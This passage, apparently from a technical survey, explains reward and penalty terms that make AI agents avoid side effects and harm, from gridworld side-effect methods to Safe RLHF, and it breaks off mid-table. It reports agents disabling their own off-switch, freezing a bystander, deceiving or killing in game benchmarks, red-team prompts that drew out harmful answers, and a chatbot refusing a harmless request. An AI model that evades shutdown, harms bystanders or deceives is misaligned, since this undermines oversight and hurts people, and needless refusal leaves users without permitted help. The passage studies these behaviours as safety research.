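Each future task i is to reach a goal state, and F(i) is the probability of that task. Krakovna and colleagues made all goal states equally likely. Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the agent needs to reach the goal from state s. With γ = 0.99, a goal ten steps away counts as 0.90 and an unreachable goal as 0. The factor D(s) is 1 in a final state and 1 − γ elsewhere, where 1 − γ represents the chance that the present task ends now. Breaking the vase makes every goal with a whole vase unreachable, so it lowers the extra reward even though no one wrote a term for vases into the reward.

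In this form the reward can turn the agent against people. One test takes place in a sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer who will eat it. Once eaten, the sushi is no longer available for any future task, so the agent took it off the belt. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent's state s with the default state s*, in which the world would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. In worlds without chance events, each goal then counts for

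γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s*))

By default the customer eats the sushi, so goals that involve it count for nothing whatever the agent does.

With this correction, agents that could compute the reward exactly left the sushi alone. They also caused no side effects in three other environments, where agents without the extra reward broke a vase, pushed a box into a corner and trapped two boxes in a puzzle. A simpler reward for being able to return to the starting state prevented the damage to the vase but not the side effects involving boxes. Both box tasks required irreversible moves, so the agent lost the simpler reward anyway and had no reason to limit the damage. On a puzzle with three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, but estimating the reward with a neural network reduced the number of trapped boxes from three per episode to about one.

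To keep the loss of task reward small, Krakovna and colleagues chose the largest w that still let the exact agents collect their full task reward, and for the neural network they required at least 90 per cent of it. This is a sensible way to set a care weight if the task must come first, but it doesn't measure how much the protected options are worth to anybody.

The main weakness, as a form of care, is that the abilities in the formula belong to the agent. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated shared kitchen. They compared their own reward with a simplified version of the future-task reward, which left out the comparison with doing nothing. Each cell gives the extra steps taken by the acting agent, followed by the extra steps its actions caused for the next cook:

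| Care term | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, task impossible | 0, task impossible | 0, task impossible | 0, 0 |
| Agent's own future returns | 1, 0 | 1, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Next cook's returns | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the salad test, the acting agent has to close the fridge so that the food doesn't spoil, which matters equally to both cooks, and both rewards lead it to do so. In the peanut test, the next cook has an allergy. An agent that plans for its own return spends one step on cleaning, which would be enough for itself, but the next cook needs a two-step disinfection. In the salt test, a tall agent puts the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter cook takes longer to reach it. In the cookie test, both rewards also lead the agent to help the next cook. It turns on an oven that it has no use for, which saves the next cook two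 steps.

### Penalties for changing what is possible

Krakovna's group had earlier proposed a penalty instead of a reward. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) scores how easily the agent can reach a state as γ^N, where N is again the number of steps. The penalty is the average, over all states, of

max(0, γ^N* − γ^N)

where N* is the number of steps from the default state and N the number from the state the agent has actually brought about. With γ = 0.9, suppose a state would have been two steps away by default. If it is now four steps away, it adds 0.81 − 0.66 = 0.15 before averaging, and if the agent can no longer reach it at all, it adds 0.81. Becoming easier to reach adds nothing. Krakovna and colleagues showed that in worlds without chance events the corrected future-task reward gives the same incentives, so it shares the tall cook's problem.

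Attainable utility preservation uses rewards in place of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave an agent a set of randomly generated rewards and penalised any action that changed how well it could pursue them:

total reward = task reward − w × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could expect on random reward i after taking action a, and Qᵢ(s, nothing) is the return it could expect after doing nothing. The idea is that actions that reduce the agent's ability to achieve one goal tend to reduce its ability to achieve others. A broken machine or a flooded floor hinders many different goals, probably including the one the designer should have specified.

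Turner and colleagues tested the penalty on five small grids. In four, the agent had to reach a goal without wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch or blocking a pallet on its way to somebody. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back. They used 30 random rewards by default but found that five were enough. This is the best evidence that abilities go together, since otherwise we would expect to need an enormous number of random rewards before one happened to protect the right thing.

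The version that learned without a model of its environment failed the off-switch test, in which the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose a random reward gives 1 point for each step the agent stays on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch at once is worth 250 points. If the agent waits one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so waiting is worth 249. The measured difference is 1, although the actual choice is between running forever and shutting down. An agent with a model can avoid this error by predicting several steps ahead.

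In these tests, the agent never finishes if the weight w is above 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can no longer earn any of the random rewards. The fraction in the formula is then 1, so the agent receives 1 − w for reaching a goal worth 1 point. The end payment in *Be Considerate* can also keep an agent from finishing, though there the agent is avoiding a bad score for other people's prospects rather than the loss of its own.

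Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for gaining ability as well as for losing it, because an agent that escapes being switched off gains ability. This makes sense for keeping an agent under control, but it is a poor form of care. An agent would be penalised for heating the oven for the next cook, because doing so changes what the agent itself could do in the kitchen.

The two groups also disagree about the default, and each gives an example that is a real problem for the other's rule. Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. If the comparison ran from the start of the episode, a robot that had rescued a vase from disposal could lower its penalty by throwing the vase away after collecting its reward. Krakovna and colleagues prefer the comparison from the start because comparing step by step misses delayed effects. In their example, a robot opens the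 door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of what happens by default, so under the step-by-step rule the robot has no reason to close the door.

Attainable utility preservation has been the most successful of these methods outside small grids. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied it to four tasks in SafeLife, a set of large, randomly generated worlds whose cells follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. With a single auxiliary reward, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with modest overhead. SafeLife patterns have no welfare, so the result is more about avoiding disturbance to the environment than caring for anyone in it.

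### Human empowerment

Empowerment applies the idea of keeping options open to a person instead of the agent. It measures how much a person's actions influence what happens next. Recent work on assistants mostly uses the form

E(s) = I(A; S_H | s)

where A is the person's sequence of actions over the next H steps and S_H is the state at the end of them. I stands for mutual information, the amount, in bits, that knowing the actions tells an observer about the outcome. Suppose a person on an open grid picks one of four directions at random. The four outcomes are different and equally likely, so E is 2 bits after one step. If boxes block two of the directions, the person stays put half the time and E falls to 1.5 bits. With boxes on all four sides, nothing the person tries makes a difference, and E is 0.

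An assistant can raise this number without knowing what the person wants. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) guides a robot with a related measure of human power, treating every open square as a place the person might want to go. In all five training runs, the robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the way so that the person could pass, although it was not given a reward for any of these steps.

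Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues object that the measure may include control over things that nobody wants to control. Krakovna and colleagues note that it depends on how many outcomes a person can bring about, not on which ones, so an agent could remove one option, add another and leave the score unchanged. The method also still requires knowledge about people. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which combines power across a person's possible goals, across people and over time, requires a model of how people would act to pursue each goal.

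The richest test so far comes from programming. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, 2025) trained a language model to suggest code up to the point where the programmer faces a real decision. They used another language model to estimate how predictable each continuation was in programs that people had written. The assistant learned to produce the longest continuation whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. If the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the running products are 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant writes the first three pieces and leaves the fourth to the programmer.

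In a study with 18 people, 78 per cent preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. Participants accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often and later deleted 26 per cent fewer of the characters they had accepted. With simulated programmers, its success rate on hard problems was nearly three times that of an assistant given ordinary fine-tuning. These results are good evidence that empowerment can describe useful help outside a grid. But Ellis and colleagues used empowerment to choose training examples rather than adding it to a task reward, so the study doesn't show how an agent would trade off the two. The study also measured benefits only to the programmer.

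Helping one person can take influence away from another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on five-by-five grids with movable boxes. They trained the assistant either to raise the user's empowerment or to help with the user's inferred goal. They ran 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities and measured how often the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. This share ranged from 27 to 96 per cent of layouts.

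The highest and lowest rates both came from the most capable assistant, which could move any box from a distance and freeze the bystander for three steps. When trained on the user's goal, it disempowered the bystander in 96 per cent of layouts. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to stop them. When trained on the user's empowerment, it disempowered the bystander in 27 per cent. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander moves at random, so the assistant had less reason to interfere. In some layouts, the assistant caused harm by doing nothing. The bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant never moved it because the user didn't need to go there.

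To protect the bystander, Yang and colleagues added the bystander's empowerment to the user's in the assistant's reward, with equal weights. They tested this on 110 layouts, in 106 of which an assistant trained on the user's empowerment alone had disempowered the bystander. The combined reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but users earned significantly less reward for reaching their own goals. Yang and colleagues know of no correct answer to how much each person should count, and with several bystanders the assistant would need to know what actions are open to each of them.

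## Text-game agents with a moral penalty

The gridworld methods require information about what other people value, or a substitute such as the number of options they have. A text adventure may involve butlers, thieves, lizards and sleeping guards, and nobody can write a value function for each. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) instead based the care term on a language model that judges whether an act is wrong from a short description of it. The agent receives a penalty for each act the model flags.

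### Twenty-five annotated games

In a text adventure, the player reads a description of a scene and types a command such as "open the door". Hendrycks and colleagues used 25 games that Infocom published in the 1980s. These games award points for solving puzzles, and they often leave harm unpenalized or award points for it. On expert players' routes to a full score, 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points were immoral by the study's labels.

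A group of students learned the games' programming language and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code, labelling the lines that run when something morally significant happens. Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Trespassing and lying count as 1, theft and injury as 2, and murder as 3. An act that is bad in itself is labelled bad even if a good reason might outweigh the badness. When two annotators independently labelled the same 42 scenarios, they agreed on the seriousness 95 per cent of the time.

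An agent's harm score is the sum of these degrees over an episode, counting only bad acts towards others, so a theft and a lie together count as much as a murder.

The agent, CALM, uses a small language model, GPT-2, to propose commands that fit the scene. A second network estimates Q(c, a), the future points to expect after command a in context c. CALM turns these estimates into probabilities and samples a command from them.

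The ordinary agents had no access to the students' labels. Their "artificial conscience" was another language model, RoBERTa, which Hendrycks and colleagues had trained on everyday moral judgements. In most experiments its only input was the command, written as a sentence such as "I take the lamp." It scored how immoral the sentence sounded, and a score above a fixed threshold flagged the command.

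### Two places for the penalty

The flag can enter the agent's learning through the reward:

new reward = game reward − 0.5 × flag

The flag is 1 for a command that the classifier labels immoral and 0 for any other. The agent learns its estimates from the new reward, so after enough experience they include the penalty.

The flag can also enter when the agent compares its options:

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − 10 × flag

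This is the rule that Behboudian and colleagues used for advice, except that the weight never fades.

In an invented example, a player needs a lamp and can steal one from a sleeping miner, with an estimated value of 3, or buy one, with an estimated value of 2. The classifier flags the theft. For two options, CALM's formula for turning estimates into probabilities is the same as the Bradley-Terry formula for raters' choices, so an option with a 1-point lead has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen.

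| Penalty | Steal | Buy | Chance of stealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 73% |
| 0.5 off the reward, once learned | 2.5 | 2 | 62% |
| 10 off the estimate | −7 | 2 | 0.01% |

Most of the difference in the table comes from the size of the penalty. If the designer subtracted 10 from the reward instead of 0.5, the learned estimate for stealing would also be −7. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the two methods using these unequal penalties, so their results don't show how much it matters by itself where the penalty is applied.

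Where the penalty is applied does matter in two other ways. An agent has to steal before it can learn from a penalty on the reward, whereas a penalty on the estimate works from the first step of training. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that agents with a penalty on the estimate behaved better throughout training, which is valuable if they train among real people.

A penalty on the reward, however, also affects earlier decisions. Suppose the only useful thing to do in the miner's hut is to steal the lamp. An agent that loses reward for theft learns that walking to the hut is worth less. If the agent's estimates come from the game reward alone, walking to the hut keeps its full value, and the agent goes there even though the only profitable command is barred.

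### Less harm at almost no cost

Each agent trained for 15,000 steps, with up to 100 commands per episode. Agents in these games tend to get stuck early, so Hendrycks and colleagues also started some runs 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the way along an expert's route. This made 125 training runs for each method. Some agents received the students' annotations as perfect moral labels instead of the classifier's predictions.

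| Agent | Progress | Harm per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among CALM's commands | 0.88% | 2.75 |
| NAIL, which follows hand-written rules | 0.88% | 2.59 |
| CALM, no penalty | 3.68% | 3.13 |
| Reward penalty, classifier | 3.68% | 2.15 |
| Action-choice penalty, classifier | 3.64% | 1.90 |
| Reward penalty, perfect labels | 3.64% | 1.26 |
| Action-choice penalty, perfect labels | 3.52% | 0.13 |
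| Human expert | 100% | 14.12 |

The action-choice penalty with the classifier reduced harm by 39 per cent and left progress almost unchanged. The paper's text gives the reduction as 64 per cent, but its tables do not support that figure. Harm fell in 22 of the 25 games. About half of the total reduction came from two games, Starcross and Moonmist, while average harm in the other 23 fell by a quarter. In Starcross, harm dropped from 10.76 to 1.47, although no version of the agent made real progress in that game.

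The penalty lowered scores so little partly because the agents played poorly even without it. They completed less than 4 per cent of the games, and picking commands at random did nearly as much harm as playing for points. Most of the harm that the penalty prevented was therefore pointless violence by an agent that was stuck. The experts' routes contain few unnecessary immoral acts but still have a total harm score of 14, so an agent good enough to finish a game would often have to incur the penalty to solve a puzzle. With 10 points off every flagged command, it would usually leave the puzzle unsolved.

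Subtracting 10 times the classifier's raw score, with no threshold, led to more harm (2.42) and less progress (3.08 per cent) than using a threshold, because every small error in the score then affected the agent's choices. Another version replaced the classifier of right and wrong with a model that estimates how pleasant a situation is. Total harm was higher than with the original classifier, at 2.44, but the most serious harm fell by a quarter, from 0.054 to 0.040 per episode. A score closer to welfare apparently detected the worst acts better and minor ones less well.

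### Wording and consequences

The main objection to penalties of this kind is that a classifier can misjudge a command from its wording. The text "I press the button." doesn't show whether the button calls a lift or floods a mine. The classifier can also flag harmless words, much like the chatbot that refused to help "kill" a Linux process. Comparing the classifier with perfect labels gives some idea of how serious the problem is. The students based these labels on what the game's code does, not on how the command sounds. With the action-choice penalty, perfect labels reduced harm by 3.00 points per episode and the classifier reduced it by 1.23, or 41 per cent as much.

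Missing context can't explain the whole gap. The classifier performed poorly even on fully described situations, with 63.4 per cent accuracy on a hard set of moral questions, and a better language model would close part of the gap without more context. Hendrycks and colleagues accept the rest of the objection, noting that a penalty on the reward comes after the act and so can take account of what happened. They suggest combining the two methods.

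Even the perfect labels are based mostly on the act and its immediate result. Releasing an evil force is labeled 2 if it has no immediate effects, whatever it does later. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues rewarded their gridworld agents for others' expected returns, so the later damage would affect the reward, but only because the designer supplied those returns.

### MACHIAVELLI

In 2023 Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced a larger benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, in which the player picks from a list of actions instead of typing commands. It has 134 games with more than 572,000 scenes. As Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, it scores conduct in three ways:

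- Violations are the number of scenes in which the agent breaks a moral rule. There are 13 kinds, including deception, stealing, killing and spying.
- Disutility is the number of scenes in which the agent's action lowers the well-being of other characters.
- Power is the agent's total influence on the world, measured through physical energy, money, other people's well-being and social standing.

Each score is a percentage of a random agent's score. Disutility is the closest of the three to a measure of welfare, but it counts harmful events regardless of severity, so an insult and a massacre each add 1.

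Pan and colleagues found that agents trained for points behaved worse, and that a conscience or a moral instruction could improve the balance between points and conduct. Mujtaba and colleagues later reran the main agents on ten of the test games, using the small language model LLaMA 2 in place of the original GPT-4. They added a method of their own that steers an agent after its training has finished:

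chance of action a = (1 − α) × agent's chance + α × classifier's chance

With α = 0, the trained agent alone chooses the action, and with α = 1, a classifier does, favouring whichever action seems least likely to involve a chosen kind of violation. The table gives points as a percentage of all points available.

| Agent | Points | Violations | Disutility | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
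| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 177 | 164 |
| Trained with an action-choice penalty | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Steered after training, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 102 | 96 |
| Steered after training, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 96 | 88 |
| LLaMA 2 with a moral instruction | 12.4 | 97 | 101 | 99 |

Playing for points clearly causes harm here, unlike in the Infocom games, so this is a better test of how much a moral penalty lowers the score. The action-choice penalty removed about nine tenths of the violations above the random level, and the agent lost 2 of its 29.7 points. This is a good trade-off, and it suggests that most of the harm wasn't necessary to earn the points.

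Mujtaba and colleagues present steering as the better method because it leads to fewer violations, but at α = 0.5 it lost almost half of the points to lower violations from 106 to 100. An agent that trains with the penalty can look for other ways to score, while a steered agent has learned only the original ways, and the classifier keeps steering it away from them. However, a designer can aim steering at one kind of conduct without retraining. When deception was the target, steering reduced it to 79, compared with 98 for the trained-in penalty. Steering can also favour violations, and Mujtaba and colleagues used it this way to bring killing and deception close to their original levels in agents that had trained with the penalty. LLaMA 2's good conduct means little, because it scored barely more points than a random player.

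A penalty for one kind of harm can also encourage another. In these games, agents steered away from killing tended to deceive and spy more, probably because these milder wrongs were often the alternative. The characters are presumably better off deceived than dead, but replacing a killing with a deception doesn't lower a simple count of violations.

The classifiers in this study read the scene as well as the action, which partly answers the objection about wording. They were right 89 per cent of the time on average and caught 90 per cent of violations. But killings are rare, with roughly 100 examples to 20,000 harmless choices. A classifier with those average rates would catch 90 of the killings and raise about 2,200 false alarms, each of which may make the agent lose points for a harmless choice.

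The benchmark's labels are also open to doubt. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), a study of an automatic misconduct detector, found that annotation errors and a bias towards answers in certain positions limit how well any detector can score on MACHIAVELLI. In one scene, the power label was attached to taking an afternoon nap instead of to posing as a rich guest, so an agent that avoids flagged actions would choose the fraud.

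### Current language models in the same games

Language models now play the Infocom games far better than the agents of 2021 did. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gave models 500 steps in each of the 25 games, let them return to earlier positions, and measured progress by puzzles solved instead of the game's points. In some runs the models also had Infocom's official hint booklets. The harm labels are still the students' labels from 2021, but because of the other changes, the figures are not directly comparable with the older ones.

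| Model | Progress | Progress with hints | Harm | Harm with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 17.2 | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 19.1 | 22.1 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 18.7 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 15.9 | 25.6 |

Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the table is still useful for understanding the trade-off between progress and harm. Grok 4 did far more harm than GPT-5 and made less progress. With hints, o3 got almost twice as far and did slightly less harm, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did over 50% more harm. Progress in these games therefore requires some harm, but much less than some models do.

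Both benchmarks remain in use. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* lists MACHIAVELLI and the TextQuests harm score among the six tests in its Risk Index for leading models. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's training on beneficial traits improved a model's result on MACHIAVELLI.

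### Moral rewards in social dilemmas

A designer doesn't need a classifier if the consequences are already numbers. In 2024 Elizaveta Tennant and colleagues trained a small language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect in every round. They called their moral rewards intrinsic because these come from a written moral principle, not from the game or human ratings. The utilitarian reward is the sum of the two players' payoffs, which is equivalent to a caring coefficient of 1 in the gridworld experiments. The deontological reward, named after the ethics of duty, is a fixed penalty of −ξ if the agent defects against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. They also combined this penalty with the agent's own payoff, which makes it a care term added to a task reward.

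Suppose two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and the victim gets 0. With ξ = 3, the agent's reward in each round is:

| Reward | Opponent always cooperates: cooperate / defect | Opponent always defects: cooperate / defect |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 |
| Utilitarian | 6 / 4 | 4 / 2 |
| Deontological | 0 / −3 | 0 / 0 |
| Own payoff plus deontological | 3 / 1 | 0 / 1 |

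An agent that maximises its own payoff defects against both opponents. The utilitarian agent cooperates with both, so a defector can exploit it indefinitely. The purely deontological agent has no reason to prefer either move against a defector. Only the combined reward leads the agent to cooperate with cooperators and defend itself against defectors, and only if ξ is greater than 1, which is the gain from betraying a cooperator.

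Tennant and colleagues found that models could learn moral strategies from these rewards, and could unlearn an earlier selfish strategy. Some of the strategies carried over to other two-player games with different payoffs. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too similar to prove that the model learned a general principle. This criticism is reasonable because a model that only learned to pick the cooperative move would also do well in any game where that move is the right one.

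*A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* lists low cost and transparency (anyone can read the formula) as advantages of such rewards, and simplicity and inflexibility as weaknesses. The formula also needs a payoff for everyone the agent affects, which is available in a two-player game but not in most situations.

Larger models without this training differ widely in how often they cooperate in the same dilemma. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) gave the prisoner's dilemma a moral setting, such as a choice about green production, and had language models play it against fixed opponents and one another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o cooperated fairly often, while DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B rarely cooperated with any type of opponent.

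## Safe RLHF: harm as a limit with an adjustable penalty

The designers of the text-game agents fixed the size of the moral penalty before training began. It is hard to choose such a number well, because its effect depends on how many points the task happens to offer. Many designers would find it easier to state how much harm they will tolerate. In constrained reinforcement learning they do exactly that: the agent maximises its task reward while its average cost, a harm score, stays at or below a limit. Training looks for the policy with the highest R for which

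C ≤ d

where R is the expected task return, C is the expected cost and d is the limit. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought this approach to language models trained on human feedback.

### From a limit to a care weight

Training algorithms maximise a single number, so the limit has to become part of that number. The usual way to do this is the Lagrangian:

L = R − λ(C − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ (lambda) is never negative. Training chooses the policy to maximize L and chooses λ to minimize it. If a policy breaks the limit, C − d is positive, so raising λ can lower L without bound, and the policy can't be the solution. If a policy stays under the limit, C − d is negative, so L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the task reward. The solution is therefore the policy with the highest task reward among those that respect the limit.

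For any given λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the agent is simply maximising R − λC. This is the familiar weighted sum with λ as the care weight, except that training now sets the weight. The simplest rule, applied after each batch of experience, is

new λ = old λ + step size × (C − d)

with λ set to zero if the result is negative. As Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, λ rises while the agent breaks the limit, which strengthens the penalty, and falls while the agent meets it, which lets training concentrate on the task.

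In the original cleaning robot example, the straight path returned 4 points and broke the vase, while the detour returned 2. Suppose the designer now allows a broken vase in at most 10 per cent of runs. A robot that takes the straight path with probability p earns 2 + 2p points on average, so the most it can earn within the limit is 2.2 points, at p = 0.1. While λ is below 2, the straight path scores higher, so the robot always breaks the vase and λ rises. Once λ is above 2, the robot never breaks it and λ falls. λ therefore hovers around 2, the weight at which the robot switched routes when the designer set it by hand. Economists call such a number a shadow price, because it measures how much the robot would gain if the limit were loosened. Allowing one more broken vase per hundred runs would earn the robot 0.02 points more per run, or 2 points per extra vase.

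One drawback is that when λ is near 2, the robot in the example can swing between always and never breaking the vase, so only the average over many updates is close to the limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may violate its constraints while the multiplier is still adapting, and that physical systems often need separate safeguards. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) summarizes results from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks in which agents without a constraint earned high returns but exceeded the safety limits. Lagrangian methods kept to the limits more consistently than constrained policy optimization, which restricts how far each update can move the policy, but neither method guarantees that any single run is safe.

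### Separate labels for help and harm

Dai and colleagues, at Peking University, needed separate scores for help and harm to apply a limit to text. Their 70 annotators first labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, including violence, privacy violations, self-harm and animal abuse. The annotators then ranked answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a refusal ranks low on helpfulness and high on harmlessness.

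Annotators agreed somewhat more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed 69.00 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety, compared with 61.65 per cent when they gave a single overall preference. They still disagreed about safety a third of the time. In spot checks, researchers approved at least 90 per cent of the separate labels but fewer than 80 per cent of the combined ones. A model trained on the single preference became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than that of a model trained with Safe RLHF.

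The reward model is an ordinary preference model trained on the helpfulness rankings. The cost model also needs a fixed zero point, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores and a limit has to be set at a particular score. Dai and colleagues used the safety labels to set this zero. They imagined an answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and gave it a cost of 0. A "safe" label then counts as a judgement that the answer is less harmful than the imaginary one, and an "unsafe" label as the opposite judgement. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a safe answer adds 0.31 to the training loss if its cost is −1, but 1.31 if its cost is +1. Training therefore pushes the costs of safe answers below zero and the costs of unsafe ones above it.

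The cost model is a learned care term because it is trained on annotators' judgments of whether an answer was dangerous. It matches welfare only roughly, because the 14 harm categories include political controversy and adult content, which need not hurt anyone, and because the method scores one answer at a time, which leaves out harm that builds up over a long conversation.

### Three updates to the penalty

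Safe RLHF adjusts λ with a slightly different rule from the simple one:

ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α × old λ × (average cost − limit)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and α is a step size. Working with the logarithm keeps λ above zero, so the penalty can shrink but never vanishes. The average cost is a moving average over recent answers.

In their third round of training, Dai and colleagues started with λ = 1, α = 0.04 and a limit of −3, so the average answer had to be well on the safe side of zero. Suppose the average cost at three successive updates is 2, −1 and −6. These costs are invented, and the updates are:

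- ln λ = 0 + 0.04 × 1 × 5 = 0.200, so λ = 1.22
- ln λ = 0.200 + 0.04 × 1.22 × 2 = 0.298, so λ = 1.35
- ln λ = 0.298 + 0.04 × 1.35 × (−3) = 0.136, so λ = 1.15

At the second update, the average harm score is −1, which is on the safe side of zero, but λ still rises because −1 is above the limit of −3. λ doesn't fall until the average drops to −6.

The language model then trains on (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ). Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the updates from growing as λ rises, so λ sets only the relative weights of reward and cost. The cost, which is the harm score, starts with 50 per cent of the total weight, rises to 55 and then 57 per cent, and falls back to 53.

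### Three training rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues began with Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model that readily gives harmful answers. In each of three rounds they collected answers from the current model, had annotators label them, trained new reward and cost models, and ran the constrained training. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the model with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers and added the successful prompts to the training set. In some of these attacks, the model refused a request but then supplied the harmful information.

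On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08 per cent to 2.45 per cent. In head-to-head comparisons judged by people, the model's Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. By the usual Elo formula, it would beat Alpaca-7B about 89 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 80 per cent on harmlessness. The care term therefore reduced harmful answers without making the model worse at its task. But Alpaca-7B was a weak starting point, with plenty of room to improve on both scores. Also, a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks went into the evaluation set, so the 2.45 per cent partly reflects kinds of attack that the model was trained on.

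To find out whether the adjustable penalty mattered, Dai and colleagues also trained models on reward − ν × cost with seven fixed weights ν (nu): 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared their answers with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 and below sacrificed harmlessness, and weights of 5 and above sacrificed helpfulness. The models with weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced, but Safe RLHF beat them too.

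This result is a little puzzling, because a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should in theory lead to the same best policy. Perhaps the right weight lay between the ones tested, or perhaps training goes better when the weight can change along the way. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) showed that the weight can be found in a separate step that takes fairly little computation. A higher λ never raises the average cost of the best policy, so they could find the right λ by repeatedly halving a range of candidates, using a small set of prompts. For one Llama model, the right λ was 0.6. Without retraining the model, they then sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward − 0.6 × cost. Smaller weights led to costs above the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness more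 than the limit required. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, still gave the best balance of help and harm among the methods they compared.

The multiplier's main advantage is probably convenience, since one training run finds a weight that seven runs with fixed weights may miss. The designer still has to choose the limit, and a limit of −3 on the cost model's scale is hardly easier to interpret than a weight of 2. Dai and colleagues lowered the limit from 0 to −3 after the first round.

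Safe RLHF also tested replacing the cost model with the raw output of a safety classifier. Harmlessness improved far less, which suggests that the rankings usefully guide training even between two answers with the same safety label. Without the safety labels, the cost model has no zero point from which to measure a violation, and the method reduces to a fixed penalty weight.

### Very safe answers can offset harmful ones

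Dai and colleagues first wrote the limit as a condition on every answer, then replaced it with a limit on the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee something about every possible answer. An average lets very safe answers offset harmful ones, a problem that Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Suppose a model answers two prompts, with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of 0 although one answer is harmful. A stricter limit doesn't rule this out, since costs of −15 and 5 average −5, which satisfies a limit of −3. The trade also doesn't make moral sense, because an exceptionally cautious reply to one user doesn't help whoever is injured by a harmful answer to another.

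The multiplier makes this worse because it falls whenever the average harm score is below the limit, which weakens the penalty on the remaining harmful answers. Peng and colleagues demonstrated this with a model whose average was already below the limit, though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with a limit on the average did not make it safer.

Their remedy, rectified policy optimization, counts only positive costs:

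rectified cost = max(cost, 0)

The two answers now have costs of 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 exceeds the limit of 0. The model trains only on the helpfulness reward for safe answers, and on both reward and cost for unsafe ones. After each batch, λ grows in proportion to the average rectified cost, up to a cap, and it never falls.

Peng and colleagues compared the methods on two starting models. They used a cost model from the Safe RLHF project to judge one set of answers and GPT-4 to judge another, mostly from different prompts. The last column gives the change in the reward model's average score.

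| Starting model | Training | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4 | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0% | 23.7% | |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
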